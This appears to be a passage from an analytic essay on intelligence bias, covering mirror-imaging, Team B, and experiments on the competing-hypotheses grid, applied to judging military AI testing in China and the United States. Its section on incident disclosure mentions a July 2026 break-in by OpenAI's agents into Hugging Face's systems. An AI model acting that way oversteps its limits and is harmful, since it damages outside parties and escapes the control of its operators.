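| Engineers complain of weak testing | Professionals are improving a working system | Testing barely exists |
| A search finds no trial reports | The reports are classified | There were no trials |
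| Officers are told they have the final say | They can overrule the machine | This is propaganda |

Any single cell in the table could be right. The error is to choose from the same column every time.

Mirror-imaging can also make a careful program look careless. PLA units have Party committees and political commissars who share authority with commanders, and one of those committees might be able to halt a system. An American who looks for an independent test office and finds none may overlook this and conclude that nobody can stop a PLA project. Heuer accepted that mirror-imaging is sometimes the only method left when an analyst has no insight into the other side's thinking, but he advised putting little confidence in the result.

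### Germ weapons, submarines and warheads

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. His advisers thought such weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear ones. Many Western officials and scientists expected Soviet leaders to reason the same way and keep to the 1972 convention. Instead, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat soon after signing it. The Boston Globe reported in September 1975 that American satellites had photographed possible germ-weapon plants, yet the program's size still surprised Western agencies in 1989.

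Soviet scientists made the same mistake about the Americans. Ken Alibek wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon and assumed that the American program had gone underground, as theirs had. In December 1991 he toured the American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. Mirror-imaging can therefore lead to suspicion as well as trust, because a state that cheats may expect its rival to cheat too.

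Assuming the worst would have given the right answer about Soviet germ weapons, but it did less well in 1976, when CIA director George H. W. Bush let a group of outside experts known as Team B challenge the official estimates of Soviet nuclear strategy. Their report for the CIA, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), named mirror-imaging as perhaps the gravest cause of American misunderstanding. Team B argued that American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too. *From the Archives* (2025), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, credits Team B with exposing errors that still affect American assessments of adversaries. Team B's complaint had a basis, because Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight and win a nuclear war.

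But Team B replaced the old assumption with an equally rigid one. It attributed the Soviet Union's habitual caution to a realistic view of the balance of power, and expected the caution to fade as the balance shifted in Moscow's favour. This theory treated both bold and cautious behaviour as signs of ambition, so no Soviet behaviour could count against it.

Team B's treatment of submarines shows how this affects the interpretation of missing evidence. Since 1971, official estimates had held that the Soviet navy would be unable to find enough American missile submarines in the open ocean to matter. Team B replied that the Soviets were spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without sound, for example by the traces they leave on the water's surface. Nobody had seen a working system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed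 some systems that the Americans had missed. It also said it was illogical to forecast that the Soviets would go ten years without success.

Team B skipped a third possibility, that the money had been spent and the technology didn't work. Its reasoning also fails on probability, because finding no sign of a system can't be a reason to believe in it more. An analyst might think, from the spending alone, that there is a 20% chance of a deployed system, and that American intelligence would have a 50% chance of spotting one. Seeing nothing should then lower the estimate to 11%. If American intelligence had no chance of spotting one, the estimate should stay at 20%.

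Team B was partly right. Soviet attack submarines are now known to have carried sensors meant to detect another submarine's wake. But no public evidence indicates that these sensors could find American missile submarines across an ocean, which was the question the estimates addressed. Team B also concluded, more modestly, that the chance of Soviet success was not zero, and it asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer.

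Team B's task was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than U.S. intelligence estimates held. The organizers chose members known for a "more somber view" of the threat and gave them twelve weeks at most. Team B forecast that the Soviets would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Cahn, a historian of the exercise, later put the actual number that year at 235.

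A state can be careless with one hazard and careful with another. The Soviet government controlled its nuclear warheads tightly, though an analyst who knew how the managers at Mayak treated radioactive waste might have expected it to be lax. For years it stored many of the warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and a special directorate of the Defence Ministry guarded them. Units needed authorization from the General Staff to launch. When the Soviet Union was breaking up, the military brought all its short-range warheads back to Russia by May 1992, and no government has confirmed that any went missing.

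Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied the Soviet and American systems, judged the Soviet safeguards against unauthorized launch stricter in some respects. He also claimed that until 1977 the unlocking code on American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, which the US Air Force disputes.

The Soviet record had gaps too. In 1962 Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes whose use depended on the officers aboard. In September 1983 a new early-warning satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Moscow controlled who could launch far better than it had tested this warning system.

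Soviet leaders probably guarded warheads more carefully than nuclear waste because a warhead that was stolen or used without orders threatened them personally, while an overheating waste tank threatened villagers in the Urals. Similarly, Chinese regulators already check chatbots for political content before launch, so the Party probably insists that military AI follow its orders. That is no reason to expect it to take the same care over whether a target-recognition system works in fog.

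### Does a grid of hypotheses reduce bias?

Heuer called his grid a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in the chapter that introduces it, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, but controlled experiments have produced less favorable results.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) was an early test of whether the grid reduces confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or overvaluing evidence for what one already believes. Its 24 participants received evidence in stages about a real explosion aboard the American battleship Iowa. The grid reduced bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis, partly because those with experience showed less bias to begin with.

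*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in the grid and were told to use it. The other half could work as they liked. Everyone had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues such as his language. The analysts knew how common each clue was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5% to 45%. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

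Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it (36%), as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). With so few people, the true effect of training could lie anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. The more telling result is that only three trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 untrained analysts. The grid has nowhere to enter them. The published probabilities imply that the clues alone fit the Acanda, a tribe with 5% of the population, about as well as they fit the Conda, so an analyst who ignored the shares could easily have picked the wrong tribe.

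The training did some good. Fifteen of the trained analysts checked how their conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong, compared with only one untrained analyst. Yet nine trained analysts gave a final answer that didn't match their own grid. Most also weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, ignoring Heuer's rule to look mainly at the evidence against it. Dhami and colleagues thought the analysts' way was better because it uses all the evidence.

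*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analyses the probabilities that the analysts gave in the same experiment, so the two papers count as one test. The trained group was slightly less accurate, but correcting the probabilities afterwards did help. Many analysts gave probabilities for the four tribes that didn't add up to 100%. A simple correction is to divide each probability by the total, so that 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% become 36%, 29%, 21% and 14%. Mandel and colleagues used a more refined correction and then averaged the analysts' answers, which together cut the error by 61%.

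Another British experiment used the version of the grid that the Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, with a case adapted from the prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The grid did not significantly change how many people showed confirmation bias, or how many gave too much weight to what they read first or last. Participants' judgement of a report's credibility depended most on whether they thought somebody might be lying. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, which pools earlier studies, links the effect of reading order to the volume of information, how much people must recall, and whether they have to answer for their conclusions. An analyst who rereads saved documents in a shuffled order may therefore gain more than one who fills in a grid from memory.

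*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 191 law students learned either the method's grid or general facts about bias, then chose questions to investigate a suspect. Both groups preferred questions that might clear him, and they ended with similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the students taught the grid said they had used it.

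Later studies cast doubt on how biased analysts are. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets given similar puzzles, about two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis without training in the technique, and 19% relied only on supporting evidence. The layout of the grid may also matter. Among 161 people at a British university, those who saw the hypotheses in rows relied less on supporting evidence alone than those who saw them in columns, as in Heuer's layout.

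None of these experiments tested mirror-imaging, because nobody in them had to judge a foreign rival who they might assume behaves as they do, or whom they had reason to dislike. There is little evidence that filling in the grid makes an analyst's conclusion more accurate. It is still a convenient record of the argument, because a colleague can see which row the analyst filled in badly.

### Scoring one's own side with the same indicators

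A more direct check on both errors is to apply every indicator to one's own country, with the same weights, and see whether the result is believable. Team B did this well once, when analysts were arguing about whether the Backfire could fly far enough without refuelling to count as a strategic bomber. Team B pointed out that the United States counted its own FB-111 as strategic, although its unrefuelled range was shorter than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire. Range therefore could not settle whether either aircraft was strategic.

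For military AI, the Pentagon is an obvious subject to study. In February 2025 it published a guidebook on how to test AI-enabled systems during development. On 28 May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation that would reduce its staff from 94 to about 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic trials independently of the people who buy weapons. Hegseth said he aimed to remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year.

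The Pentagon published a testing guidebook in February and halved its independent test office in May. If the PLA had done the same, many American analysts would have called the guidebook safety-washing. They should be ready to draw that conclusion about the Pentagon too, or to name a difference that they would also accept in China's favour. The table compares several indicators. The American entries include a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and Replicator, a program announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems.

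| Indicator | PLA | Pentagon | Reading that is fair to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidance on testing | Regulations on equipment trials | AI testing guidebook | Somebody has thought about testing; no proof of trials |
| Independent testers | Not established from open sources | An office set by law, about half its former size | American evidence is stronger, but weaker than it was before May 2025 |
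| Human control | The commander decides | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Neither phrase requires a person to approve each strike |
| Haste | Three to six months for many small orders | 18 to 24 months for thousands of systems | Alarming only if units use the product before trials |
| Complaints from inside | Journal articles that seldom name a system | Reports to Congress that name systems and faults | American complaints are easier to check |

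The same standard can give different verdicts on the two countries. Outsiders learned of the American cut within days, and the test office has to report to Congress every year. A search of American records is therefore much more likely to find independent testing where it exists, so finding none would be more damaging than finding none in Chinese records. Analysts still have to reason the same way about both countries. If they treat a Chinese engineer's complaint as a confession, they have to treat an American engineer's complaint as one too.

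An analyst can make the comparison stricter by setting aside the reports to Congress and judging American testing only from the kinds of source that exist for China (journal articles, tenders and army newspapers). If the Pentagon then appears to test hardly anything, the method understates American testing and probably understates the PLA's as well. A colleague can also remove country names from the documents before the analyst grades them, although details such as unit names will often reveal the country.

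A bad score at home doesn't excuse a bad score abroad. Two careless programs are more dangerous than one.

### How late outsiders learn of failures at American companies

The same comparison works for incidents. American technology companies operate under a free press and can be sued, yet they have kept failures quiet for long periods. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Executives told the staff that April, but the public didn't find out until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and it announced this in October. These were security failures, not cases of AI escaping control, but they show how long a company can stay silent about a problem that many of its employees know of.

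The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was different because it had a victim outside the company, Hugging Face, which could investigate its own computers and report what it found. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's test machines, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them.

Suppose half of all serious incidents at open companies become public within six months, and half of those still hidden come out in each later half-year. After a year, 75% are public. An analyst who thought it 50% likely that a company had an incident a year ago, and has heard nothing since, should lower the estimate to 20%. Incidents in secret programs can stay hidden much longer. The Soviet government took almost 32 years to admit the explosion at Mayak, and the evidence from Sverdlovsk took 13 years to reach outsiders. If it takes ten years for half of a secret program's incidents to emerge, only 7%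 are public after a year, and silence lowers a 50% estimate only to 48%.

These invented delays are, if anything, too short. Nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still hidden, so the known cases are the ones that came out soonest. An analyst should compare incidents of the same age, but even then, comparing counts of American and Chinese AI failures from 2026 would mostly show how fast each country discloses them. If an analyst finds no incidents in a secret program for a recent year, the report should say "no known incidents," because "no incidents" would be a guess.

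### Corrections an analyst can make

The easiest correction is to consult native readers early. A fluent foreigner can translate a Party slogan correctly without knowing that every institute in the country printed it that month, which someone who has worked in a Chinese laboratory or a Russian ministry probably would know. It is best to ask two such readers separately, without telling them the analyst's theory, and to write down their answers before they talk to each other. ProPublica consulted its outside experts on the Wuhan dispatches only after publishing its article. Native readers have biases too. An émigré who suffered under a government may readily believe the worst of it, and one with family still there may be careful about what he says.

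A second correction is to commission a written case for the opposite conclusion. Team B's experience suggests that its writers should see the same evidence, have enough time, and be free to report that the original judgement was right. They shouldn't be chosen for their opinions unless someone with the contrary opinion gets equal space. They should also check that the rival explanations exclude each other, which the Los Alamos scientists failed to do in the Mayak case when they treated everyday carelessness and an accident as alternatives.

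An analyst working alone can do a smaller version. Dhami and colleagues recommend "consider the opposite" techniques, which have better experimental support than the grid. In a 1984 experiment, people who imagined how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way became less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked. An analyst who searched for test tenders and found none could ask, "If I had found one, would I have called it a fluke?" Dhami and colleagues also report that one session of a video game that taught players about confirmation bias reduced it for at least two months.

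Averaging several analysts' estimates, as Mandel and colleagues did, is another easy improvement, but it removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If every analyst assumes that the PLA is reckless, the average will reflect that assumption. The group needs people who start from different assumptions, such as an engineer, a China specialist and someone who has run weapons trials.

Finally, analysts can record dated forecasts with probabilities. For example, an analyst might give a 10% chance that a PLA tender will cite China's mandatory standard for AI agents within a year of the standard's publication. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. This forecast would score 0.01 if no such tender appears and 0.81 if one does. Lower is better, and an analyst who always answers 50%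 scores 0.25 whatever happens. One result means little, but over several dozen forecasts, a colleague who keeps predicting American-style institutions, or keeps predicting none, should start to see that bias in their scores.

Forecasts about tenders, standards and appointments can be scored within a year or two, but a forecast that a PLA unit will skip its trials may never be scored. An analyst could therefore do very well at predicting the PLA's administrative decisions and still be wrong about how it tests its systems.
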